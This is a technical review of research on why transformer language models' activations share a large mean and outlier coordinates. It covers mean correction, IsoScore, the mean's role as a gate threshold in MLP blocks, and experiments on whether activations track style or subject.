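A shift in the mean can make large values far more common. Suppose a coordinate's deviations from its mean follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the mean is 0, the coordinate's values are more than 5 away from zero about once in 1.7 million tokens. If the mean is 3, this happens about once in 44 tokens, roughly 40,000 times as often. The bell curve is a reasonable approximation here, because subtracting the mean made the values fit one much better.

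This helps explain why pooled histograms look alike even in their tails. If the most extreme values come mainly from coordinates with large means, those values will recur in almost any text.

The finding is useful for training with 4-bit numbers, where a few large values force the computer to round all the others coarsely. Rounding the mean and the deviations separately cut the resulting increase in loss from 2.70% to 1.19% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and from 1.03% to 0.81% in a 7-billion-parameter model.

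### Why a few coordinates dominate

Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, and the contribution of coordinate i to the cosine between u and v is

uᵢ · vᵢ / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

If the two tokens' deviations from the mean are independent, a coordinate with mean mᵢ adds, on average, about mᵢ² divided by the squared typical length to their cosine. Because the means are squared, one large mean can outweigh hundreds of small ones. If one coordinate has a mean of 3 and the other 767 have means of 0.1, the first has a squared mean of 9 and the others' squared means total 7.67, so the first accounts for 54% of the average cosine.

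*All Bark and No Bite* applied this formula to 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The table shows the share of the average cosine that came from the three largest coordinates. XLNet is another transformer from 2019.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.64 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
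| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

These coordinates can also determine which tokens look similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosine similarities explained only 4.6% of the variation in the old ones. In the last layer of GPT-2, the new similarities explained 82% after they removed one coordinate but only 23% after they removed three.

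Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is an artefact of a few coordinates and not a property of the whole space. This distinction depends on the choice of axes, because a shared mean lies along one direction, and rotating the axes can put it on a single coordinate or spread it over all of them without changing any cosine. The mean's concentration in a few of the model's coordinates still needs explaining, because a random direction would be spread over many.

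In their 2023 work on privileged bases, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes had values above 6 or below −6. The researchers tested two possible causes, LayerNorm and rounding errors.

LayerNorm treats coordinates separately. Replacing it with a version that treats all directions alike left the tails of the distribution as heavy as before, or made them slightly heavier.

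Rounding errors also depend on the axes, but rotating all the matrices of this modified model after training barely changed the loss. Training with built-in random rotations, which did not harm the predictions, also counts against rounding errors as the explanation. With the same rotation everywhere, the heavy tails disappeared from the residual stream but remained in the coordinates in which the blocks compute. With a different rotation for each connection, the tails almost disappeared from those coordinates too.

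After ruling out other explanations, Elhage and colleagues provisionally attribute the large values on particular coordinates to Adam, which rescales each parameter's update separately and so treats the axes differently from other directions. They didn't test this by training a model with another optimiser. Even if they are right, Adam would explain only why the large values fall on those coordinates. A rotation doesn't change the mean share, so the experiments don't explain why there is a shared mean.

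### Correcting for the mean

One can test how much a similarity owes to these effects by removing them and measuring again. There are three common corrections:

- Subtract the shared mean m from every vector.
- Standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, zᵢ = (xᵢ − mᵢ) / σᵢ, where σᵢ is taken over many tokens.
- Subtract the mean, then remove the few directions in which the remaining vectors vary most, called the top principal components. Mu and Viswanath proposed this method in 2018 under the name "all-but-the-top".

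Subtracting the mean isn't always enough, because a coordinate can have a large variance as well as a large mean. Consider four tokens with the vectors

(15, 1), (15, −1), (5, 1) and (5, −1).

Among the four vectors (15, 1), (15, −1), (5, 1) and (5, −1), the cosine between the first two is 0.99, and so is the cosine between the first and third. Subtracting the mean, (10, 0), gives (5, 1), (5, −1), (−5, 1) and (−5, −1). The two cosines are now 0.92 and −0.92, so they still depend mostly on the first coordinate. Standardising also divides the first coordinate by 5 and leaves the second unchanged. Both cosines become 0 because the two coordinates now count equally.

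Timkey and van Schijndel compared the corrections by measuring how well the cosines between words matched human ratings of similarity after each one. Standardising worked best overall, improving the match in all but the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most layers, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates have exceptionally high variance. Removing seven principal components usually helped too, but the match remained poor in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2.

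After the correction, the last layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers. The last layers therefore still contained the information about word meaning, but a few coordinates had obscured it in the uncorrected cosine similarities.

Subtracting the mean lowers the average cosine in any data that has a shared mean, so the drop is not evidence by itself. The test is informative only if it compares particular pairs. If two recipes remain more similar to each other than to a court ruling after the subtraction, their similarity doesn't come only from the shared mean. Removing principal components is riskier because a high-variance direction may be the one that separates recipes from rulings.

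### Cosine and IsoScore

Researchers also disagree about how to measure anisotropy. Rudman and colleagues designed IsoScore to measure how evenly the variance is spread over all directions. For n coordinates, Meyer and Buys give the formula as

IsoScore = ((n − δ² · (n − √n))² − n) / (n · (n − 1))

where δ measures how far the variances are from being equal. IsoScore is 1 when δ is 0 and 0 when δ is 1. The variances don't change when we add the same vector to every activation, so IsoScore doesn't either. The average cosine can change from 0 to nearly 1.

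The same vectors can therefore be anisotropic by average cosine and isotropic by IsoScore, or the reverse. The first case occurs when vectors have a large shared mean and evenly spread deviations, which gives an average cosine near 1 and an IsoScore of 1. The reverse occurs when vectors are scattered symmetrically along a single line through the origin, which makes both measures 0.

In experiments with African languages, Meyer and Buys also found that average cosine and IsoScore changed independently. Across the nine models, penalizing cosine lowered the average cosine in the last layer by 0.18 to 0.69 but changed IsoScore by at most 0.011. A penalty designed to raise IsoScore raised it by 0.001 to 0.029 and changed the average cosine by less than 0.1 in either direction.

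Both measures are valid, but they suit different questions. Cosine is the relevant one for explaining why activations look the same from text to text, because it responds to the mean that the texts share. It is also relevant to Machina and Mercer's claim about Pythia, since, according to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Machina and Mercer used a measure that responds to the mean.

### Token frequency and learning dynamics

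The distinction matters for a recent theory in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026). The theory builds on earlier evidence that common and rare tokens behave differently. For example, Puccetti and colleagues argued in 2022 that token frequency drives outlier dimensions.

Bernas and colleagues tracked each token's starting vector during training, beginning after an initial period. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the vectors of frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance from that position. The correlation was weak or absent in two EuroBERT models (−0.2 and +0.1), which were trained on a more even mix of languages.

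They reason that if vectors vary only slightly around a centre, training will favour a few directions. If the vectors lie near a smooth curved surface, moving a small distance t along it changes the vector by about t in directions along the surface, but only by about t² in directions pointing away from it. A weight's gradient is proportional to the input it multiplies, so if t is 0.1, weights that act on the directions along the surface would receive updates about ten times as large as weights that act on the others. The layers would then rely more on the directions along the surface, which would strengthen those directions further.

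To test this, they estimated the main directions of variation in ten models from activations in the first 30% of training. They then compared the gradients along these directions with those along an equal number of other directions. In the middle layer of EuroBERT-610m, the squared gradient per direction was 21 times as large along the main directions as along the others early in training, and 2.3 times as large in the last 30%. Most models showed a similar decline, but at the output of EuroBERT-610m's first layer, the ratio rose from 69 to 256.

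The result follows partly from the setup of the comparison, because the directions were chosen for having the largest deviations. The gradients are products of the activations' deviations and the errors in the output, so we would expect them to be largest in those directions.

They also subtracted the mean before estimating the directions and computing the gradients, and they measured anisotropy with a variant of IsoScore. Their theory therefore explains why deviations from the mean concentrate in a few directions. It doesn't explain why the mean is far from zero, or why the MLP blocks in Qwen3-0.6B move it further away as training continues.

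## What does the shared mean do inside the model?

The shared mean is the same for every input, so it can't distinguish one input from another, but it can still affect the model's computation, as the intercept does in a linear regression. Tuomi argues that in Phi-2 and several other small models, the shared mean keeps most of the MLP's hidden units off by default, so that only a large enough deviation from the mean switches one on.

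The comparison with the untrained copy showed that the mean in Phi-2 points in nearly the same direction for any sample of prose. The direction is somewhat different for code and almost unrelated for a single repeated token.

Many parts of the network contribute to the shared mean. The first layer's two blocks supply 28% of the component along the mean at layer 8, and most other blocks add a little in roughly the same direction. The total varied between tokens by only about 12% of its average, although the individual contributions varied by 25% or more of theirs. Between 41% and 47% of the component comes from bias parameters, which the network adds regardless of the input. In three models without such parameters, including Qwen2.5-1.5B, the layers have to compute all of it.

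### The mean as a threshold

Each hidden unit takes the dot product of the normalised activation vector with a weight vector w and adds a bias c. It then applies a function such as GELU, which returns large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps most negative ones close to zero. Tuomi calls this function a gate. We say a gate is on when its input is positive.

Now write the normalised vector as b + d, where b is its mean over many tokens and d is the deviation. The gate's input becomes

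w · (b + d) + c = (w · b + c) + w · d

The part in brackets is the same for every token. Tuomi calls it the resting input, since it's what the gate would receive from an exactly average token. The gate turns on only if w · d outweighs it.

At layer 10 of Phi-2, the median gate had a w · b of −1.226 and a bias parameter of −0.022. Suppose a gate has these values, and its w · d is 2.0 for a token in the recipe and 0.5 for a token in the ruling. Its inputs are then about 0.75 and −0.75, so it is on for the first token and off for the second. Without w · b, the inputs would be 1.98 and 0.48, and the gate would be on for both.

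Across four layers, the median size of w · b was 48 to 56 times that of the bias parameter, and w · b was larger in more than 99.9% of gates. The typical gate was on for 7.6% of tokens, compared with 48% in an untrained copy.

Arithmetic partly explains this. The resting input is also the gate's average input, so if gates are usually off and their bias parameters are tiny, w · b will usually be negative. But this doesn't explain why the bias parameters stay tiny, when training could have used them to set the threshold and used the mean instead. In Pythia-410M, they start at zero and stay within 0.04 of it throughout training, while the typical size of w · b reaches 0.84 to 0.95 by step 4,000.

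Gates with a higher resting input are on more often, with a rank correlation of about 0.95, but Tuomi also warns that this is close to a tautology. The resting input is the average of a gate's inputs, and how often the gate is on is the fraction of those same inputs that exceed zero, so the two would agree in almost any network. When Tuomi shuffled the resting inputs among the gates, the correlation was still 0.87 to 0.93.

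Replacing b with a random vector of the same length lowered the correlation to between 0.06 and 0.09, which Tuomi takes as evidence that b's direction matters. This comparison seems to have a similar weakness, because w · b is by definition the gate's average input and the product of w with a random vector isn't. Changing the activations while the model runs gives better evidence.

### Removing the mean

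Tuomi changed each token's component along the shared mean at one layer of Phi-2:

x′ = x + (α − 1) · (x · u) · u

Here u is the shared mean of the raw vectors, scaled to length one. An α of 0 removes the component along u, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 2 doubles it. Scaling this component also changes the part of it that varies between tokens, but that part is small. As a control, Tuomi subtracted the same amount along a random direction.

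At layer 10, gates normally fired strongly, with an output above 0.5, about 1% of the time. Removing the component raised that rate by 8.6 percentage points, making strong firing about nine times as common, while the control raised it by only 0.15 points. Removing half the component raised it by 2.3 points, and doubling the component eliminated most strong firing. The results were similar at layers 6 and 14. In the untrained copy, firing barely changed.

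The predictions changed too. Tuomi measured this by KL divergence, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Removal gave a divergence of 1.43 at layer 6, 0.52 at layer 10 and 0.27 at layer 14, compared with 0.020 to 0.025 for the control.

Removing the mean at one layer understates how much the model depends on it, because later layers gradually rebuild it. After removal at layer 6, the activations' alignment with the mean was back to normal by layers 26 to 30. When Tuomi removed the mean at all the measured layers from layer 6 on, the KL divergence was 4.38. The log-probability of the correct next token fell by 4.75 on average, equivalent to dividing its probability by about 116. Starting at layer 14 instead gave a KL divergence of only 0.55, so most of the dependence is in the earlier and middle layers. In the untrained copy, removal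 from layer 6 on gave a KL divergence of 0.65. The untrained copy is a weaker control than removing a random direction from the trained model, but Tuomi reports the random-direction control only for single layers.

### Is it the direction that matters?

These results have two other possible explanations. The gates might only need the activation vector to be long enough, whatever its direction. Or removing the component might shorten the vector, so that normalisation enlarges what is left. To test both, Tuomi moved the removed component onto a different direction at layer 10, which kept the vector's length about the same.

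| Direction the component was moved to | Cosine with the mean | Rise in strong firing (points) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (removed) | – | 8.45 | 0.516 |
| The mean with its coordinates shuffled | −0.003 | 8.40 | 0.950 |
| Random | 0.011 | 7.78 | 0.484 |
| Sum of the output vectors of function words | 0.096 | 7.40 | 0.395 |
| The mean at layer 18 | 0.940 | 0.27 | 0.004 |

Substituting a random vector of the same length was almost as bad as substituting nothing, which counts strongly against both alternatives. Substituting layer 18's mean worked, but this result is less informative because that mean points in almost the same direction as layer 10's.

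Another test added random noise that averaged to about zero. Noise along the mean did 8 to 42 times as much damage as equally strong noise along a random direction. We would expect this if the mean acts as a threshold that many gates share, because a shift along it moves all their inputs at once. The result also suggests that the model depends on this component being steady as well as present.

### The repeated token

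These tests put the model into states that real text might never produce. Feeding Phi-2 one token repeatedly gave a related result without any editing. The standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by became 8 to 15 times as large, which shrank the component along the mean from 6.8 to 0.9 at layer 8. At layer 24, gates went from being on 8.7% of the time to 79.1%.

The loss of the mean is probably only part of the explanation. Removing the mean directly raised this share by only 24 points, and a gate with no resting input should be on about half the time. Since LayerNorm's divisor grew so much, something else in the vector must have become very large, and it may have turned gates on.

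The effect occurs only with extreme inputs. Repeating the first two tokens of a document still inflated the divisor, but repeating the first four didn't. When Tuomi put an ordinary prompt after the repeated tokens, gate activity mostly returned to normal within two or three tokens.

### Other models and the OPT exception

Tuomi repeated the single-layer removal in two other models. It increased the share of time that gates were on by 32 points in Pythia-1.4B and 30 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 0.01 points for a random direction. The KL divergences were 3.60 and 0.59, respectively. Qwen's gates have no bias parameter, so their resting input is just w · b.

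Tuomi also excluded the first 16 positions in these models, but this doesn't always exclude massive activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that even without the first token, a single direction in the middle layer held 92% of the variance in Pythia-1.4B, compared with about 4% in GPT-2. They attribute this dominance to massive activations. Part of the damage to Pythia's predictions may therefore come from disturbing massive activations at later tokens. The change in gate activity is harder to explain this way, because it is too large to come from a few tokens.

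In Phi-2, the shared mean and the massive activations point in mostly different directions. The cosine similarity between them was at most 0.27 in the middle layers.

Tuomi calculated w · b for eight models, which requires only the weights and average activations. In six of them, including GPT-2 Medium and TinyLlama, the typical resting input was negative and came mainly from w · b. It was much more negative in GPT-2 Medium, where the median ranged from −1.52 to −0.99 across the layers measured, than in TinyLlama, where it ranged from −0.21 to −0.07.

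The two exceptions were OPT models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In these, the mean that builds up in the residual stream does push gates off, by about 0.5 to 0.6, but LayerNorm's learned bias pushes them on by almost the same amount, leaving a total of about 0.006. OPT models are the only ones in the survey that use ReLU as their gate function, so we can't tell whether the exception is due to ReLU or to something else about OPT.

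### A constant preference for common words

The shared mean can also affect predictions without going through any gate, because the constant part of the last activation vector adds the same amount to a word's score in every context.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found that in many models this raises the scores of common words. They gave eight models 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each and looked at the last layer's activations. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median value was among the largest 1% of all values in the layer. Then they set all the outliers to zero and checked how often the model still predicted the next token correctly.

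| Model | Outlier coordinates | Accuracy | Accuracy without them | Distinct tokens predicted | Distinct tokens without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
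| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In the first five models, removing the outliers made predictions less accurate but more varied. Keeping only the outliers made Pythia-12B predict just 195 different tokens, most often "the".

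They also looked at how these models predict rarer words. In contexts where Pythia-12B predicts "States", its 36 outlier coordinates still add about 5 to the score of "the", roughly as much as when it predicts "the". The other 5,084 coordinates outweigh this by adding more to the score of "States". The outliers thus add a roughly constant bias towards common words, and the rest of the vector supplies the context-specific information.

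OPT-13B, Gemma-9B and Stable-12B don't fit this account. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outliers' contributions to the scores of the words they favour add up to nearly zero. Stable-12B loses a lot of accuracy without its outliers, but its predictions become less varied.

Outliers are one way for a model to favour common words, but it can do so without them. At step 500 of training, Pythia-12B had only one outlier, yet it already predicted words like "the" and "and" too often. By step 4,000 it had 38, but only 11 of them were among the 36 in the finished model.

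The mean in Phi-2's middle layers may have some connection to the outlier coordinates of the model's last layer. When Tuomi removed the mean at layer 16, the correct token's log-probability fell by 0.88 at function words and 0.36 at content words, in a test of only 16 sentences. The mean also overlaps partially with the outlier coordinates. The 20 largest contain 10% to 23% of its squared length, compared with 0.8% for an evenly spread vector.

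### Evidence that large coordinates matter little

Older results seem to contradict these findings, but they come from narrow tests. *All Bark and No Bite* reports that zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. In BERT, there was less of a mismatch between a coordinate's contribution to cosine similarity and its effect on predictions. The experiments zeroed one coordinate at a time, in one of the last four layers. No gates come after the last layer, so a test there can't provide evidence about thresholds. A huge coordinate can also have little effect on the prediction if it adds about the same amount to every word's score, because softmax cancels any amount that all the scores share.

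In *BERT Busters* (2021), Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues zeroed outlier coordinates at every layer instead. Zeroing two outliers among BERT's 768 coordinates raised its loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing two random coordinates raised it only to 2.31. Zeroing the outliers only in the last layer did little harm, and the harm grew as they included more layers. In GPT-2, zeroing one coordinate raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but zeroing six multiplied perplexity by more than 300. Differences in how many coordinates and layers were zeroed therefore explain much of the apparent conflict.

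A direction spread over many coordinates, like the mean in Phi-2, would be even harder to detect by zeroing one coordinate at a time. Macocco and colleagues found large effects in the last layer alone, but they removed up to 38 coordinates together and used much larger models.

Kovaleva and colleagues also found that further training could largely make up for the loss of both outlier coordinates in BERT. When they removed the coordinates after fine-tuning the model for various tasks, its scores fell by 8.6 to 44.1 points. When they removed them before fine-tuning, so that the other weights could adjust, the scores fell by only 0.7 to 2.9 points.

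### Does the function explain the sameness?

If the mean sets thresholds, activations can look alike and still lead to different predictions, because the mean determines how large a deviation must be to switch a gate on, and the text determines which gates receive a deviation that large. Training would also tend to preserve the mean once many gates depend on it.

The mean's role in setting thresholds doesn't explain its size. The threshold depends on the product w · b, so a mean half as long would work equally well if the weights along it were twice as large. In Phi-2, only about 0.5% to 1.4% of a typical weight vector's squared length lies along the mean, so there is plenty of room for larger weights in that direction. A large mean also doesn't have to set thresholds. OPT-6.7B has a random-pair cosine of 0.99, one of the highest in the survey by Holmström and colleagues, yet in the two smaller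 OPT models that Tuomi tested, the mean's effect on the gates cancels out.

We also don't know whether the mean arises because the gates need a threshold. Tuomi trained a model with 160 million parameters and no working attention, and its gates ended up on 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% in an otherwise identical model with attention. So a model can develop these thresholds even if it sees only the current token. But this was one run of each model, and the comparison doesn't show whether the need for a threshold created the mean or the gates adapted to a mean that was already there.

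Tuomi's single-author study covers models with at most 2.7 billion parameters. The evidence that the mean affects gates is strong for Phi-2 and fairly good for Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the same removal had the same effect. Tuomi ran the replacement test and the removal at many layers only on Phi-2, with 23 documents each. For larger models, including Qwen3-8B with its random-pair cosine of 0.99, the threshold role is a reasonable guess, and repeating the removal and replacement on them could test it.

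## Do activations follow style more than subject?

The remaining explanation is that activations depend more on style than on subject. English news articles about football, economics and cooking would produce nearly the same distribution because they share a language, script and register.

Shared style explains some cases better than others. A cake recipe and a court ruling differ in register and format as well as in subject. If their histograms match, shared style can explain it only through broad features the texts have in common, such as language and script.

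To make the explanation precise, suppose we have texts on several subjects, each in several styles, and write the average activation vector of one text as

x = m + a + b + e

Here m is the shared mean, a depends only on the subject, b depends only on the style, and e is the remainder for this text. Let A², B² and E² be the average squared lengths of a, b and e. If these parts are independent, the expected squared distance between two texts is 2E², plus 2A² if their subjects differ, plus 2B² if their styles differ. Under this explanation, B² is much larger than A².

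For example, let ‖m‖² be 90, A² be 1, B² be 4 and E² be 5:

| What two texts share | Expected squared distance | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and style | 10 | 0.95 |
| Style only | 12 | 0.94 |
| Subject only | 18 | 0.91 |
| Neither | 20 | 0.90 |

The prediction is that changing the subject hardly moves the activations (from 10 to 12), while changing the style moves them a lot (from 10 to 18). But even texts that share neither subject nor style have a cosine of 0.90, all of it due to the shared mean m. So in a model with a large shared mean, style can explain only a small part of the raw similarity. Style matters more in models where the mean's share is small, or after the mean is subtracted.

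### Ten subjects in twelve styles

The 24,000 sentences used for the curve fitting on GPT-2 and Pythia models suit this question well because they combine each of ten subjects with each of twelve styles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all of them. The subjects include economics, computer science and American football. The styles include Japanese, Spanish, all upper case, all lower case, and angry and childish tones.

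One experiment used these sentences to test whether subject or style does more to make activation vectors in GPT-2 Small alike. Take angry sentences about economics. They share a subject with childish sentences about economics, and a style with angry sentences about football. The experiment computed

(cosine with the same-subject sentences) − (cosine with the same-style sentences)

and averaged this over many choices of subjects and styles. A positive result means that subject has the stronger pull, and a negative one means that style does.

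The angry tone, the childish manner and all lower case had the most consistent effects, in one direction or the other. Text in all lower case also stayed relatively distinctive in later layers. So some styles clearly affect the vectors, but the experiment doesn't show that style outweighs subject in general.

The differences shrank steadily with depth. Perhaps the later layers blend subject and style into whatever the next prediction needs. But a growing shared mean would have the same effect, because the expected difference between the two cosines is

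(A² − B²) / (average squared length)

If m gets longer while a and b stay the same, the difference shrinks even though neither effect has weakened. The average cosine in GPT-2 does rise steeply in the last layers, as Ethayarajh found. But the shared mean may not fully explain the pattern, which was similar after reducing the activations to the principal components that hold 90% of the variance. That step normally subtracts the mean.

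Subject does have some effect on GPT-2's activations. Song and Zhong found that, once they subtracted the shared mean, activations were more alike for passages on the same topic than for other passages.

### Guessing the style from a histogram

A second experiment on the same sentences tested pooled histograms directly. For each of the six GPT-2 and Pythia models, it used 80% of the sentences to estimate a smoothed histogram p for every layer and every combination of subject and style. It then gave each remaining sentence a score for each of the 120 combinations:

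score = Σ over layers, Σ over values v of log(p(v) + ε)

The small constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The classifier's guess is the combination with the highest score. The method can succeed only if the histograms differ.

The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of the classifier's guesses for a category that are right with the share of the category's members that it finds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.08 for style and 0.10 for subject.

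Japanese text had very high scores in all six models. Text in Spanish or all upper case had moderately high scores. Text in all lower case was easier to recognise than most of the remaining styles, but its pattern was closer to that of ordinary English. Many scores for subject were between 0.2 and 0.35.

The prediction therefore holds for language and capitals, which change the histogram more recognisably than subject does. But subject scores were still two to three and a half times chance, so subject changes the histogram too. Some of the best subject scores, those for American football and effective altruism, are harder to interpret because the classifier assigned too many sentences to the same few combinations.

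In four of the models, restricting the classifier to extreme values, from the small secondary peaks in the tails, raised the average F1 by 0.06 for style and 0.03 for subject. In the two smallest Pythia models, the restricted classifier failed almost completely. So a few dozen extreme values per layer are enough to detect style in some language models, but not in all.

A high score is possible even when the histograms look almost the same. Suppose two styles produce bell curves whose widths differ by 5%, which would be hard to see in a plot. Each value then adds only 0.0023 on average to the difference in log-likelihood. But one token in GPT-2 Small has 9,216 values over its 12 layers. If they were independent, the total would be about 21, which corresponds to odds of more than a billion to one. Real values aren't independent, so the true odds would be lower, but a histogram that barely changes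 can still be enough to identify Japanese reliably.

### Script and word order

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, separated script from language. They took sentences with the same meaning in many languages and converted those from languages with other scripts, such as Hindi and Chinese, into Latin letters, which changed only the script and not the content.

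They looked at the hidden units of the MLP blocks in two Llama and two Gemma models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They also looked at the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break activations down into many rarely active components. For each unit, they estimated how often it is active in each language and computed the entropy of those frequencies. A low entropy means the unit is active mainly in one or a few languages. They then compared the sets of language-specific units for two versions of a text by their Jaccard similarity, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either.

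The similarity between original and romanised text was typically below 0.3 in Llama-3.2-1B. The overlap between romanised Hindi and English was close to zero. Even removing the accents from romanised text produced a largely different set of units. The larger models could translate romanised text fairly well but showed the same separation, so the cause isn't simply that the models can't read it.

Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect. For Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and languages in Cyrillic script, the similarity between the sets before and after shuffling was often above 0.7. Chinese, Japanese and Thai have no spaces between words, so their stability may depend on how the shuffling identified words, but Korean does have spaces. Some languages in Latin script were less stable, though only in the autoencoder features. The units' activation frequencies and the entropies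 stayed nearly identical.

Shuffling a sentence's words destroys much of its meaning, so this result is good evidence that some activation statistics can stay the same while the content changes drastically. But it doesn't compare style with subject, because a shuffled article about cakes still has all its words about cakes. Verma and colleagues also selected units for being specific to a language, which favours units that respond to script, and they didn't measure the residual stream. Their results show that script has a large effect and word order a small one, but they don't measure the effect of subject.

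### The same question in different words

Much smaller changes of style give a different result. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) wrote 16 versions of each of 14 questions, such as whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and which country Lisbon is in, for a total of 224 prompts. The versions cover every combination of two options for each of four features: the phrasing, the wording of the restrictions on the answer, an irrelevant preamble, and the format instructions.

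Guda ran the prompts through 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and recorded the residual stream at the last token. Guda then removed the component along the direction that raises the score of the predicted token, and found the few directions along which the remainder varied most across prompts. A typical instruction-tuned model (one trained further to follow instructions) had about four such directions.

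These main directions separated the prompts by question, whereas they should have separated them by wording if style mattered more than subject. Guda compared the cosines between prompts with the same question to those between prompts with different questions, using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation. In eight instruction-tuned models, d was between 1.55 and 1.91, a very large difference. In the versions without instruction tuning, it was between 0.47 and 1.35.

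Rephrasing had little effect on these directions, with an effect size of at most 0.063 in the instruction-tuned models and at most 0.26 in the others. In describing the method, Guda says that the directions track surface form, but these measurements contradict that.

In the rest of the residual stream, which includes more than 99% of the dimensions in nearly all the models, prompts with the same question were instead slightly less alike than prompts with different questions, with a d of −0.21 to −0.28 in the same instruction-tuned models. The design may explain part of this. Two prompts with the same question always differ in at least one of the four features, whereas one in 16 pairs with different questions agrees in all four. If this part of the stream encoded only the wording, d would therefore be slightly negative. But Guda also found negative values for prompt sets without this design,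 so there must be another cause.

In further experiments, Guda found that changing the wording, clutter or format barely affected how variance was spread over directions, but including more distinct items spread the variance over many more directions. This is weaker evidence against the style explanation than it seems, because the calculation subtracts the mean over the prompts. If a style change shifted the activations for every prompt by the same vector, the result would stay the same, however long that vector was.

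Measuring at the last token also favours subject, because the model is about to give a one-word answer there, and the right answer depends on the question and not on the wording. An average over all tokens might give more weight to wording. Still, this is good evidence that rephrasing a question in the same language changes activations much less than asking a different one, at least at the position where the model answers.

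### One bus journey and many news items

Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, compared style and subject in literary texts. Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* tells the same story, about an incident on a bus, in 99 styles. Félix Fénéon's *Nouvelles en trois lignes* reports many different events in one terse, ironic style. The researchers took 73 texts from each book, in French and in English translation. GPT-4o then rewrote the bus stories in Fénéon's style, and the news items in Queneau's styles, to give four groups:

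| | One style | Many styles |
|---|---|---|
| One subject | Bus story, rewritten | Bus story, original |
| Many subjects | News items, original | News items, rewritten |

They ran all the texts through 12 models that produce one vector per text. They reduced the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together, and measured the average distance of each group's points from the group's centre.

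The decisive comparison is between the two original groups of texts, so it doesn't depend on GPT-4o's rewrites. In 9 of the 12 models in French and 11 of 12 in English, activations were more spread out for the news items, all in one style, than for the bus story in 73 styles. If style mattered more than subject, the bus story's activations should have been more spread out.

Style had some effect too. Rewriting the news items in many styles increased their spread in every model. The effect was inconsistent for the bus story. In 7 of the 12 models, the English version in many styles was less spread out than the English version in one style.

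This finding may not apply to language models in general. Ten of the 12 models are embedding models, which developers train to place texts with similar meanings close together, so we would expect subject to matter more in them. The other two, XLM-RoBERTa and DistilBERT, are general language models. XLM-RoBERTa was an exception in both languages, with more spread from style than from subject, and DistilBERT was an exception in French. The only other exception was All-RoBERTa, an embedding model. Two general models are too few to settle the question, and UMAP can distort distances, so it would be worth repeating the comparison on the full vectors of ordinary language models.

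### News articles, papers and code

*Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* (2022) ran a small experiment on two ordinary language models, the OPT models with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The inputs were four articles from the news site Vox, three machine learning papers and three pieces of code, two of them from the Linux kernel. The paper cut each text to 512 tokens, took the vectors of ten tokens near the end, and computed the cosines between these vectors at every layer.

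Most vectors were similar at the start of the network. In later layers they became less similar overall, but similarities emerged within some groups. The vectors for the papers resembled one another, as did those for the two pieces of kernel code. The vectors for the Vox articles didn't, although the articles come from one publication and presumably share much of its style. In the last layer of the smaller model, all the vectors became more similar again, but those for texts of the same kind remained the most alike.

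The author had hoped to find groups based on style but concluded that shared knowledge was the more likely cause. The Vox articles support this, because they are the only group with a similar style but different subjects. The papers and the kernel code can't be used to separate the effects of style and knowledge, since texts in each of these groups share both. The sample has only ten texts, and the author didn't check how similar the Vox articles are in style, so this is little more than a useful counterexample.

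### Directions for style

Other researchers have found directions in activation space that correspond to style. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, looked for the writing style of individual users in Llama-2-7B-chat. For each text that a user had written in response to a prompt, they had another model write a neutral response to the same prompt. The style vector is the average difference between the two activations:

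style vector = average of (activation for the user's text − activation for the neutral text)

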